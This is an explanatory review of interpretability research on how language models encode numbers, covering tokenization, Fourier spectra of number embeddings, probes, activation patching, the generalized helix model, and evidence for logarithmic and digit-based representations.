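# How language models combine rough size and exact digits when they represent numbers

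## Number tokens, hidden states and Fourier analysis

A large language model converts text, including numbers, into vectors, which are long lists of values, and computes with them. Researchers who study how models do arithmetic have found two kinds of information in the vector for a number such as 108. One part of the vector changes gradually with the number's size, so its values for 108 are close to those for 110 and far from those for 900. Another part repeats at fixed intervals along the number line, most strongly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and so indicates whether the number is even and which digit it ends in.

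Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, use 15 + 93 as their running example, which shows why a model would need both the rough size of the answer and its last digit. With only the rough size, a model could place the answer near 110 but could not choose between 107, 108 and 111. With only the last digit, it could work out that the answer ends in 8, which fits 8, 98, 108 and 508 equally well. Together they give 108, the only number within five of 110 that ends in 8.

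Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, and from numbers of one to three digits.

### How tokenizers cut up numbers

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The model has one learned vector for each vocabulary entry, so it has a vector for 108 only if its vocabulary includes 108 as an entry, which some vocabularies don't.

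Older vocabularies came from byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. It gives numbers no special treatment, so 710 may get its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Zhou and colleagues give 520 as the largest number that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, can represent with a single token, while Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Convergent Evolution*) count 819 single-token numbers below 1,000 for the same model. Probably the unbroken run stops at 520 and the vocabulary has gaps above it, which would explain the difference. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has an unbroken run from 0 to 361 for numbers with a space in front (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry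 to Do Addition*).

Newer tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. Meta's open Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The GPT tokenizer cuts longer numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to group the digits from the right, as 8, 302 and 080, GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Google's Gemma 2 splits every number into single digits, as Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) note in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, and so does Qwen. Splitting numbers into digits may be better for small models, since tokenizers with longer digit chunks reduced the performance of models with under a billion parameters in the experiments of *Number Cookbook* (2024).

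Single-digit tokens make number vectors harder to study. Llama 3 has an input vector for 108, which a researcher can compare with those for 107 and 109. Gemma 2 has separate vectors for 1, 0 and 8, so any representation of the whole number has to form later, inside the model. Most of the research therefore uses models with number tokens, which are whole numbers that the tokenizer treats as one unit. *All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in Llama, Pythia and GPT-J, names its dependence on a "cooperative" tokenizer as its biggest limitation, which also applies to much of the field.

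### From embedding to logits

The learned vector with which a token enters the model is its token embedding. From there the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Zhou and colleagues write this as

h^(ℓ) = h^(ℓ−1) + Attn^(ℓ) + MLP^(ℓ)

where h^(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, also called the hidden state. The two additions do different jobs. Attention moves information between positions, and only forwards: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. In the prompt "15 + 93 =", the vectors for 15 and 93 start out at separate positions, and the model predicts the answer at the position of the equals sign. So attention has to bring the two numbers there, or bring something already computed from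 them.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, W^U, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For arithmetic, it often helps to keep only the logits of the number tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on, which peak at 108 if the model answers correctly.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, researchers can apply W^U before the final layer. The logit lens computes W^U h^(ℓ) at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there. Applying W^U to Attn^(ℓ) or MLP^(ℓ) alone gives that component's direct contribution to the logit of each candidate answer. The method is approximate. Later layers may demote a token that leads at layer 10, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, and information that later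 layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Finding nothing with the logit lens at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has computed nothing by then.

### Waves over the number line

Suppose a model has number tokens for 0 to N − 1. Stack their embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) as the rows of a table. Reading down any one column then gives a sequence of N values, one for each number, and the discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a sequence as a sum of waves. Fu and colleagues apply it to all the columns at once:

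F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The sum runs over n from 0 to N − 1, and the frequency ν takes the values k/N for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1. The factor exp(−2πiνn) is a point on a circle of radius 1. Each time n goes up by one, the point moves by a fraction ν of a full turn, so it returns to its start after a period of T = 1/ν numbers. If a column rises and falls with period T, the products add up to a large sum. Otherwise they mostly cancel. F_ν has one entry per column, and its squared length, ‖F_ν‖², is the power at period T. The total power over all frequencies equals the sum of the squared lengths of the embeddings, so the transform divides all of the variation among the periods.

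Suppose there are ten numbers and a single column, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. At period 2 the factor exp(−πin) is also 1 for even n and −1 for odd n, so every product is 1, the sum is 10, F is 10/√10, and the power is 10. At all other frequencies the terms cancel exactly, so all the power is at period 2. At ν = 0, for example, the factor is always 1, so the sum is five 1s plus five −1s, which is 0.

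A second column can hold the number n itself, from 0 to 9. Its values form a straight line, which never repeats, so no single wave can capture it and its power spreads across frequencies. Leaving aside ν = 0, which only reflects the average, the line has power 26.2 at period 10, 7.2 at period 5, 3.8 at period 3.3, 2.8 at period 2.5 and 2.5 at period 2. (Frequencies above one half mirror those below, so half the spectrum is enough.) Adding the alternating column raises the power at period 2 to 12.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The combined spectrum falls as the period shortens, then jumps at period 2. Such a jump above the neighbouring frequencies is called a Fourier spike.

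With only ten numbers, the line's power is concentrated at period 10, where a signal for the last digit would also appear. A longer range separates the two. For N = 1,000, the line has nearly ten thousand times as much power at period 1,000 as at period 10. It also helps if N is a multiple of the periods of interest, since the power of a period that does not divide N spreads over several frequencies. Kantamneni and Tegmark used N = 360 for GPT-J because 360 has more divisors than 361.

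A spike at an odd-looking period can be a harmonic of a simpler pattern. For example, a column that is 1 for numbers ending in 8 and 0 for all others repeats every ten numbers. Because it jumps to 1 once per cycle instead of varying smoothly, the Fourier transform gives it equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The spike at 2.5 is a harmonic of the period-10 pattern and does not mean that anything happens every two and a half numbers.

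Papers also use different cutoffs between long and short periods. Zhou and colleagues apply the Fourier transform to GPT-2 XL's logits and number the waves so that the k-th has period 520/k. They call a wave high-frequency when k is 50 or more, which means a period of 10.4 or shorter, so period 10 is just inside the cutoff.

### Reading a vector and changing it

A spectrum adds up power over all the columns, which discards how the numbers lie relative to one another. Probes test for this arrangement. A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train on the vectors while the language model stays frozen. To predict a number's size, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. To predict a residue, the remainder n mod T, it computes T such sums and picks the largest. Random guessing is right 1/T of the time, so Fu and colleagues report Cohen's κ, which is (accuracy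 − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T). For the last digit, where T = 10, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 0.5, and 10% gives 0.

Fu and colleagues prove that Fourier power at period T or its harmonics is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read n mod T better than chance. Their counterexample is an embedding with a single column, e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋, where ⌊n/T⌋ counts the full blocks of T below n. Take T = 10, A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999, so that the probe has to read the last digit. The power at period 10 is the same for B = 0.03 and B = 50, but the probe's accuracy is very different. With B = 0.03, every number ending in 8 has a value between 40 and 43 and every number ending in 9 has one between 45 and 48, and a linear probe classifies all the last digits correctly. With B = 50, the numbers 107, 108 and 109 have the values 535, 540 and 545, and the last digits cycle along the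 line a hundred times. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy is at most 10.9%.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, train a circular probe. This is a matrix that projects a hidden vector onto a plane where the ten digits have target positions evenly spaced around a circle, with digit t at (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10). The angle of the projected point gives the digit, so a point at 288 degrees is read as 8. Each digit place has its own probe, so three probes should return 1, 0 and 8 for 108. On the circle, 9 and 0 are neighbours, as they are when counting upwards, whereas a probe that reads digits off a single line has to put them at opposite ends.

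A successful probe of either kind shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe might even compute the sum itself from the two operands. Sun and colleagues checked for this with three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. Small neural-network probes could read the operands' digits at layer 5 with accuracies from 88% to 100%, but probes for the sum's first digit became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have predicted that digit accurately at layer 5. Even so, the authors do not claim that the probes find a clean copy of the answer, and think it more plausible that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information.

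To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles, Levy and Geva took prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. Chance would give 0.1%, so the circles matter to the output. But the low success rate means either that the model has other representations to fall back on or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3.

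Activation patching is the more general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark run a model on a clean prompt, such as 15 + 93, and save the vector at the first number's position in a given layer. They then run a corrupted prompt, such as 42 + 93, replace the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and measure how much the logit for 108 rises compared with the unpatched corrupted run. They average this over 100 pairs of prompts. A large rise means that the output depends on the information in that vector. They also patch in a fitted approximation instead of the real vector to test whether a simplified description keeps the information the model needs.

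Patching clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other. If two components can each supply the last digit, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test of necessity would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The numbers 15 and 25 have the same last digit, so a patch between prompts that differ only in those numbers cannot detect the part of the vector with period 10. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and corrupted prompt can also change the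 conclusion.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a further risk of patching only some directions within a vector. The chosen direction may be a blend of two unrelated ones, one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, and another that affects the output but does not normally carry the information in question. A patch along the blend shifts the answer as hoped, although the model never used that direction to represent the number. The risk applies most to edits like Levy and Geva's, which change only two directions per digit.

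## One formula for both parts: the generalized helix

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a single formula for number vectors, which adds a straight line for size to several circles for remainders. They fitted it to three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They explored mostly in GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's, then checked whether the formula also fitted the other two.

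### Number vectors after GPT-J's first layer

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer. They chose this point over the raw token embedding because earlier work had found layer 0 influential in numerical tasks.

They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A number's position along the first direction is its first principal component. This position is close to a linear function of the number from 0 to 99, but it jumps at 100.

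The tokenizer does not explain the jump directly, since GPT-J has a single token for 99 and a single token for 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and they fit their formula only to 0 to 99. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the plot, because a jump along one direction shows that something shifts at 100, but the same line and circles could continue on the other side. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also suggests a milder reading, in which the number of digits matters but much less than the number's size. In its analysis, the number of digits explained 8% to 15% of the variation in the distances between number vectors, while the logarithm of the number's size explained 55% to 63%.

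The distances between GPT-J's vectors also reflect size. Over 0 to 99, the vector for a + δ gets farther from the vector for a as δ grows, though more and more slowly. If the vectors held only patterns of period 2, 5 and 10, the distance would fall back to zero whenever δ was a multiple of 10.

The Fourier transform of the 360 vectors has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the spike at 2 disappears when Kantamneni and Tegmark include 361 numbers instead of 360. This is at least partly because a transform over 361 numbers contains only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in 361 steps. Period 10 would need 36.1 cycles and period 5 would need 72.2, so most of their power stays at 36 and 72 cycles. Period 2 would need 180.5, halfway between two available waves, so the spike from a pure even-odd pattern reaches only 64% of its full height. Kantamneni and Tegmark count this sensitivity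 as a limitation of their Fourier analysis. They keep period 2 because it mattered when they patched fitted vectors into the model and because neurons in later layers respond to it.

### The formula, with 37 as an example

The formula is

helix(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a, so it is the same for every layer and model. C is a matrix with nine columns and one row for each entry of the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. Each column of C is a direction in the model's vector space, and the formula multiplies each direction by its value in B(a) and adds the results. C has to be fitted separately for each layer and model.

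With only one period, the points trace an ordinary helix. As a increases, the point moves around a circle and steadily along an axis, like the thread of a screw. With four periods there are four circles but still one axis, so the authors call the shape a generalized helix.

For the period-10 entries, dividing 37 by 10 gives 3.7 turns. Whole turns don't change the position, so the point is at 0.7 of a turn, or 252 degrees, where the cosine is −0.309 and the sine is −0.951. The same method gives the other entries. The table lists the entries for 37, for its neighbour 38, and for 47, which has the same last digit as 37.

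| Entry of B(a) | a = 37 | a = 38 | a = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| cosine, T = 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| sine, T = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine, T = 5 | −0.809 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| sine, T = 5 | 0.588 | −0.588 | 0.588 |
| cosine, T = 10 | −0.309 | 0.309 | −0.309 |
| sine, T = 10 | −0.951 | −0.951 | −0.951 |
| cosine, T = 100 | −0.685 | −0.729 | −0.982 |
| sine, T = 100 | 0.729 | 0.685 | 0.187 |

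The numbers 37 and 47 have the same entries for periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only in their positions on the line and the period-100 circle. Between 37 and 38, those two positions barely change, but the parity flips and the points on the period-5 and period-10 circles move by 72 and 36 degrees.

The sine for T = 2 is zero in all three columns because sin(πa) = 0 for every whole number a. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The sine's column in C is always multiplied by zero, so only eight of the nine functions contribute to the representation.

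Periods 2, 5 and 10 come directly from the spikes in the spectrum, while the line and the period of 100 rest more on judgement. In a blog post that accompanies the paper, Subhash Kantamneni explains that the authors added the line to represent a number's size because it is hard to see how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone. The spectrum also had many strong waves with long periods, so they were cautious and kept only 100, because of its large magnitude and because people write numbers in base 10. However, a transform over 360 numbers cannot single out a period of 100, since the nearest waves it contains have periods of 90 and 120.

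The fit also cannot show that the wave of period 100 repeats, because the wave completes exactly one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 and trained linear probes at the last token to recover the sine and cosine of the answer for every period up to 150. The answers run up to 200, which is two cycles of 100. The probes reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which supports the choice of 100 and suggests that the helix may lack circles for 20 and 50. However, the probes read the vector in which the model forms the sum, while the helix describes the vectors of the numbers it adds.

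The helix also leaves out part of the last-digit pattern, because it has no circles for two of that pattern's harmonics, periods 3.3 and 2.5. Zhou and colleagues found a spike at period 2.5 in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, along with spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

### Fitting the helix and checking the fit

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit C separately for each layer, using the vectors at the position of the first number in prompts of the form "a+b=". Attention cannot draw on later positions, so the vector for a cannot depend on b. The 10,000 prompts therefore give only 100 distinct vectors per layer, one for each value of a from 0 to 99.

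PCA then projects these vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 100. This discards no variation, because 100 vectors can vary in at most 99 independent directions. Next, linear regression finds the nine coefficients in each dimension that bring C·B(a) as close as possible to the actual values. Reversing the projection turns the resulting 100-row matrix into the full C.

The authors also fitted versions with fewer circles and, for each number of circles, kept the combination that worked best when patched into the model. In Pythia-6.9B, the best three-circle version dropped period 2, the best two-circle version kept periods 10 and 100, and the best one-circle version kept only period 100.

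In GPT-J, the columns of C are nearly at right angles to one another, so each circle lies in its own plane and a later layer could read one circle with little interference from the others. Their length grows roughly with the period, so the period-100 circle is the largest and the period-2 pattern is the smallest. This comparison leaves out the linear column because its multiplier runs up to 99, while a sine or cosine never exceeds 1.

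Only the linear column and the sine column of period 100 are not at right angles to each other, probably because the two functions are correlated. From 0 to 99, the sine is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so it tends to fall as a rises, and its correlation with a is −0.78. If the model's scale for size bends slightly, the regression can fit the bend by combining the line and the sine along the same direction.

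A formula with nine functions might fit anything, so the authors ran several checks. In one, they shuffled the number labels before fitting; the vector for 37 might be labeled 82, for example. The resulting formula had no useful effect when they patched it into the model, which means the helix depends on the real order of the numbers. In another, they fitted C on 80% of the numbers and patched in the predicted vectors for the other 20%, and the helix still beat a PCA baseline.

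They also tested whether the shape is continuous. They fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, ..., 93 into the fitted space. The held-out numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This tests only the slow part of the helix. The same test would be harder to pass on the period-10 circle, where numbers ending in 3 would have to land in an empty gap between those ending in 2 and 4. The authors do not report trying it.

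These checks show that the formula captures real structure, and GPT-J also behaves almost the same with a fitted vector as with the real one. The checks don't establish that a straight line is the right curve for size, and other researchers argue for a logarithm. On some other tasks, such as integer division, the fit does worse than a plain PCA baseline, so the vectors probably hold more than the formula describes.

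Evidence from other models is strongest for the waves. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The models showed no such agreement for ordinary word pieces, which were used as a comparison.

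### A straight line in the Fourier spectrum

As the ten-number example showed, a straight line contributes to the Fourier spectrum at every frequency. The size of this contribution is easy to calculate, and we need it to tell which features of a spectrum are evidence for circles.

Take a single column that holds the number itself, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1. The wave with index k completes k cycles over the whole range and has period N/k. Write r = exp(−2πik/N), so that the transform needs the sum S = 0 + r + 2r² + 3r³ + … + (N − 1)r^(N−1). Subtracting rS from S leaves

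S − rS = r + r² + … + r^(N−1) − (N − 1)r^N

For k between 1 and N − 1, r^N equals 1, and the powers r to r^(N−1) add up to −1. The right-hand side is therefore −1 − (N − 1) = −N, which gives S = −N/(1 − r). The distance between 1 and r is 2 sin(πk/N), so after the transform's factor of 1/√N the strength of the wave is

|F| = √N / (2 sin(πk/N))

The strength is proportional to 1/sin(πk/N). It falls smoothly as k rises, and for small k doubling the index roughly halves it.

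With N = 1,000, the wave at k = 1, which has a period of 1,000, is 318 times as strong as the wave at period 2. On the same scale, the strength is 31.8 at period 100 and 3.24 at period 10, so the longest wave is about 98 times as strong as the one at period 10. The waves on either side of period 10, at k = 99 and k = 101, have strengths of 3.27 and 3.21, so the strength does not peak at period 10. More than 99% of the line's power lies at periods longer than 10, and 61% lies in the longest wave alone (counting its mirror image).

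A line therefore appears in a spectrum as low-frequency power, so "linear" and "low-frequency" largely describe the same thing. The many long-period waves in GPT-J's spectrum need not each have their own circle, because a model that stored only size would produce them too.

Neither the line nor the break at 100 produces a spike at period 10. Suppose a column is 0 for the numbers below 100 and 1 for the numbers from 100 to 359. Both ranges contain a whole number of tens, so at periods 2, 5 and 10 the products cancel completely within each range and the break contributes nothing. Only a pattern that depends on the digits within each block of ten can raise the power at these periods above the power at nearby periods.

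Power at period 10 is not by itself a sign of such a pattern. In the counterexample that Fu and colleagues use in their proof, the embedding with B = 50 is simply 5n, a straight line, yet it has as much power at period 10 as the embedding with B = 0.03. The two differ at the neighbouring frequencies. With B = 0.03 these have almost no power, so period 10 stands out as a spike, while with B = 50 the power at period 10 lies on a smooth slope. Their theorem concerns the amount of power at a period and its harmonics, and even a straight line has some power there.

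### Where size ends and remainders begin

A line and a slow wave look so alike that researchers have to choose where to divide rough size from exact remainders, and they have not all chosen the same place.

Zhou and colleagues draw the line by frequency, with a cutoff at index 50, which is a period of 10.4. To justify the cutoff, they tested the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition questions with only one wave left in the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. With only the wave of period 2, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, but they formed a bell-shaped spread around the correct number. Zhou and colleagues argue that long waves approximate the answer and short waves make it exact.

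Under this scheme, a wave of period 100 has an index of about 5 and counts as rough size. The helix instead represents it as a circle, as it does the last digit. Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5 and 10, which fall below Zhou and colleagues' cutoff, and 20, 50 and 100, which fall above it. None of the recovered periods lies between 10 and 20, so a cutoff of 12 or 15 would sort them the same way. The two schemes differ on whether periods from 20 to 100 count as size or as remainders.

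Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a version with the four circles and no line, which did nearly as well as the full helix on addition. They infer that the model adds mainly with its Fourier features. That may be so, but the result does not show that size is unimportant, because the period-100 circle still carries some information about size. It gives each number from 0 to 99 its own angle, 3.6 degrees from the next, and its sine alone accounts for 61% of the variation of a straight line over this range. Removing the line does lose some information about size, because the circle places 99 right next to 0.

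Slow waves can largely replace a line over larger ranges too. Štefánik and colleagues built a probe for the numbers 0 to 999 from sine waves, with no linear term, and let training choose the period, height and starting point of each wave. In six models from the same three families, the probe recovered a number's value from the hidden vectors with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers.

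A circle carries rough or exact information depending on how precisely the model can place a point on it. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, 18 degrees apart at period 20, 7.2 at period 50 and 3.6 at period 100. An error of 5 degrees would leave the last digit clear on the period-10 circle, but on the period-100 circle it could turn 37 into 36 or 38.

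## Lines, logarithms and digit circles: what different probes find

The helix is one of several descriptions of how language models represent numbers. Other researchers who studied similar vectors reported a straight line, a logarithmic scale, one circle for each decimal digit, or a set of sine waves. They used different models, ranges of numbers and methods. Some measured which differences between vectors are largest, while others trained a probe to find any information it could use. Most of these descriptions can be true of the same vector.

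### Size along a single direction

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, using 1,000 questions for each length. These models have one token per digit, so the researchers took each number's vector at its last digit, when the model has processed the whole number. They trained a linear probe on these vectors.

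The probe predicted log₂ of the number, because direct regression on values from 10 to 10 billion was unreliable. The word "linearly" in the title therefore means that a weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the logarithm, not that the model spaces numbers evenly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites the paper as evidence that linear targets work better than logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison.

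The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but at every layer fewer than half of them were within 1% of the true number. Both results are possible because the numbers span such a wide range. The logarithms in the test have a standard deviation of about 8.6, so a probe that explained 99.9% of their variation would still typically miss the number by about 20%. Probes with a hidden layer did no better, so the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. That inference is weak because a small network trained to predict size may never learn to use the digit patterns that others have found in Mistral-7B.

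They also added the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's residual stream at layers 14 to 19, counting any increase in the model's answer as a success. The answer increased in 73% of cases. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The direction affects the size of the answer, but this test doesn't show that it can control the size precisely.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, asked how models space numbers along such a direction. They chose numbers in clusters around successive powers of ten and prompted each model to copy a number. They applied PCA to the vectors at the final equals sign and kept the first principal component from the layer where it explained the most variation.

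They measured the gaps between the average positions of successive clusters and fitted β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. On an evenly spaced scale, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, so β is 1. A β below 1 means the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that varies most closely with a target, here the numbers themselves. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the order along the PCA direction matches the numerical order exactly.

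| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the values for all six models are much closer to 1 than to 10. The value for Llama-3.1-8B is doubtful because the direction barely keeps the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41. PLS gives higher values for every model, and AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that it distorts the spacing because it is fitted to an evenly spaced scale. The value for Mistral-7B is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28.

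Numbers gain a digit at each power of ten, so a direction that tracked only a number's length would look logarithmic too. To test this, the researchers ran the same analysis on random letter strings of matching lengths. In every model, the main direction explained less variation for letters than for numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the letter strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers, so much of the apparent logarithmic pattern in that model could be due to length.

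### Distances between numbers

Reducing vectors to one dimension with PCA discards everything outside the main direction. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli compared whole vectors instead. Weber's law is a finding from psychology that how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, so 100 and 120 are about as hard to distinguish as 10 and 12. A logarithmic scale would explain this, since it puts pairs with equal ratios at equal distances.

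Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the resulting vectors for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. His main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. He tested whether the distances follow the difference between the numbers themselves, between their logarithms, or between the numbers raised to some power.

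The logarithm fit the distances better than the plain difference did in both models, at all 16 of the later layers chosen in advance. In the best layers of Llama, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances, against 14% to 32% for the plain difference. The best-fitting power was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, added later, showed the same pattern with a looser fit. Nouns as common as the numbers showed no such pattern, so word frequency alone does not explain it.

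In the split mentioned earlier, the logarithm accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. Cacioli concludes from this that digit structure is secondary to size. But the 8% to 15% covers only how many digits a number has, not how much the vectors vary with the last digit, since 37, 38 and 47 all have two digits.

His choice of numbers would also have hidden such variation. Of the 17 test numbers above 9, 16 end in 0 (the exception is 15), so those 16 share the same point on any circle of period 2, 5 or 10.

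Cacioli planned to test for leftover periodic patterns only if his three curves fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 at most layers for some model and type of quantity. The lowest R² was 0.68, so he never ran the test. His statement that there was "no evidence of residual periodic encoding" therefore does not show that there was none. The R² threshold was also a poor way to decide whether to run the test, because size can explain most of the variation in distances while a smaller periodic pattern remains.

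The behavioural results were more mixed. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that they could not just compare digits. Llama answered 78.5% correctly overall, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. He estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart reliably. Estimates for humans range from 10% to 25%, but the confidence interval for Llama runs from 4% to 36%.

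Qwen showed a similar dependence on the ratio. Mistral scored 74.8%, but the absolute difference predicted its answers better than the ratio did. Mistral scored only 50% when choosing the larger of two numbers written in digits. Cacioli attributes this to instruction tuning that left the model unable to use its magnitude information. That explanation is doubtful, since he reports that both models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in his patching experiment. The format of the question may have caused the failure.

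All of Cacioli's tests on durations and physical distances showed the same logarithmic pattern in the vectors, but both main models did no better than chance when comparing these quantities. The questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at conversion. He had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

He also moved vectors along a direction that predicts the logarithm of the number. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. (His table and text give different sizes for the layer 23 effect, 0.1 and 1.1 points.) Because he fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 vectors, many directions would have fitted perfectly,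 and the one he tested at layer 23 may not be the one the model uses.

Closed models do not expose their vectors, but researchers can ask them how similar two numbers are. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) did this for every pair of integers from 0 to 999 with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One is based on the numbers' logarithms and, apart from a small adjustment for zero, equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The other is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200.

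On average, the logarithmic measure and edit distance together explained 72.6% of the variation in the ratings. The logarithmic measure alone explained about 61% and edit distance alone about 21%. Replacing the logarithmic measure with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 56.7%. Writing the numbers as int(…) made the ratings depend less on edit distance and writing them as str(…) made them depend more on it, but both measures still influenced the ratings in each case.

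They also found both measures inside Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at layer 25 trained to predict the logarithmic distance between the two numbers reached a correlation of 0.917, and another trained to predict edit distance reached 0.650.

String similarity can lead models to wrong answers about numbers. If a model has to pick the test tube closer to a required 785 parts per million, and the choices are 685 and 791, the right answer is 791. A model that compares the numbers as strings will pick 685, because it differs from 785 in only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 36.9% of such three-digit cases and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five digits, the error rates were 47.0% and 0.41%.

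### Circles for digits and tables of waves

Edit distance depends on a number's digits, which Levy and Geva probed for directly. They trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On average across layers 3 and up, the base-10 probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Probes for other bases mostly stayed below 20%, although base 5 did better.

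Mistral splits numbers into single digits, unlike Llama, so the similar results suggest that digit circles do not depend on single-digit tokens. The probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. At layer 14 of Llama, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty".

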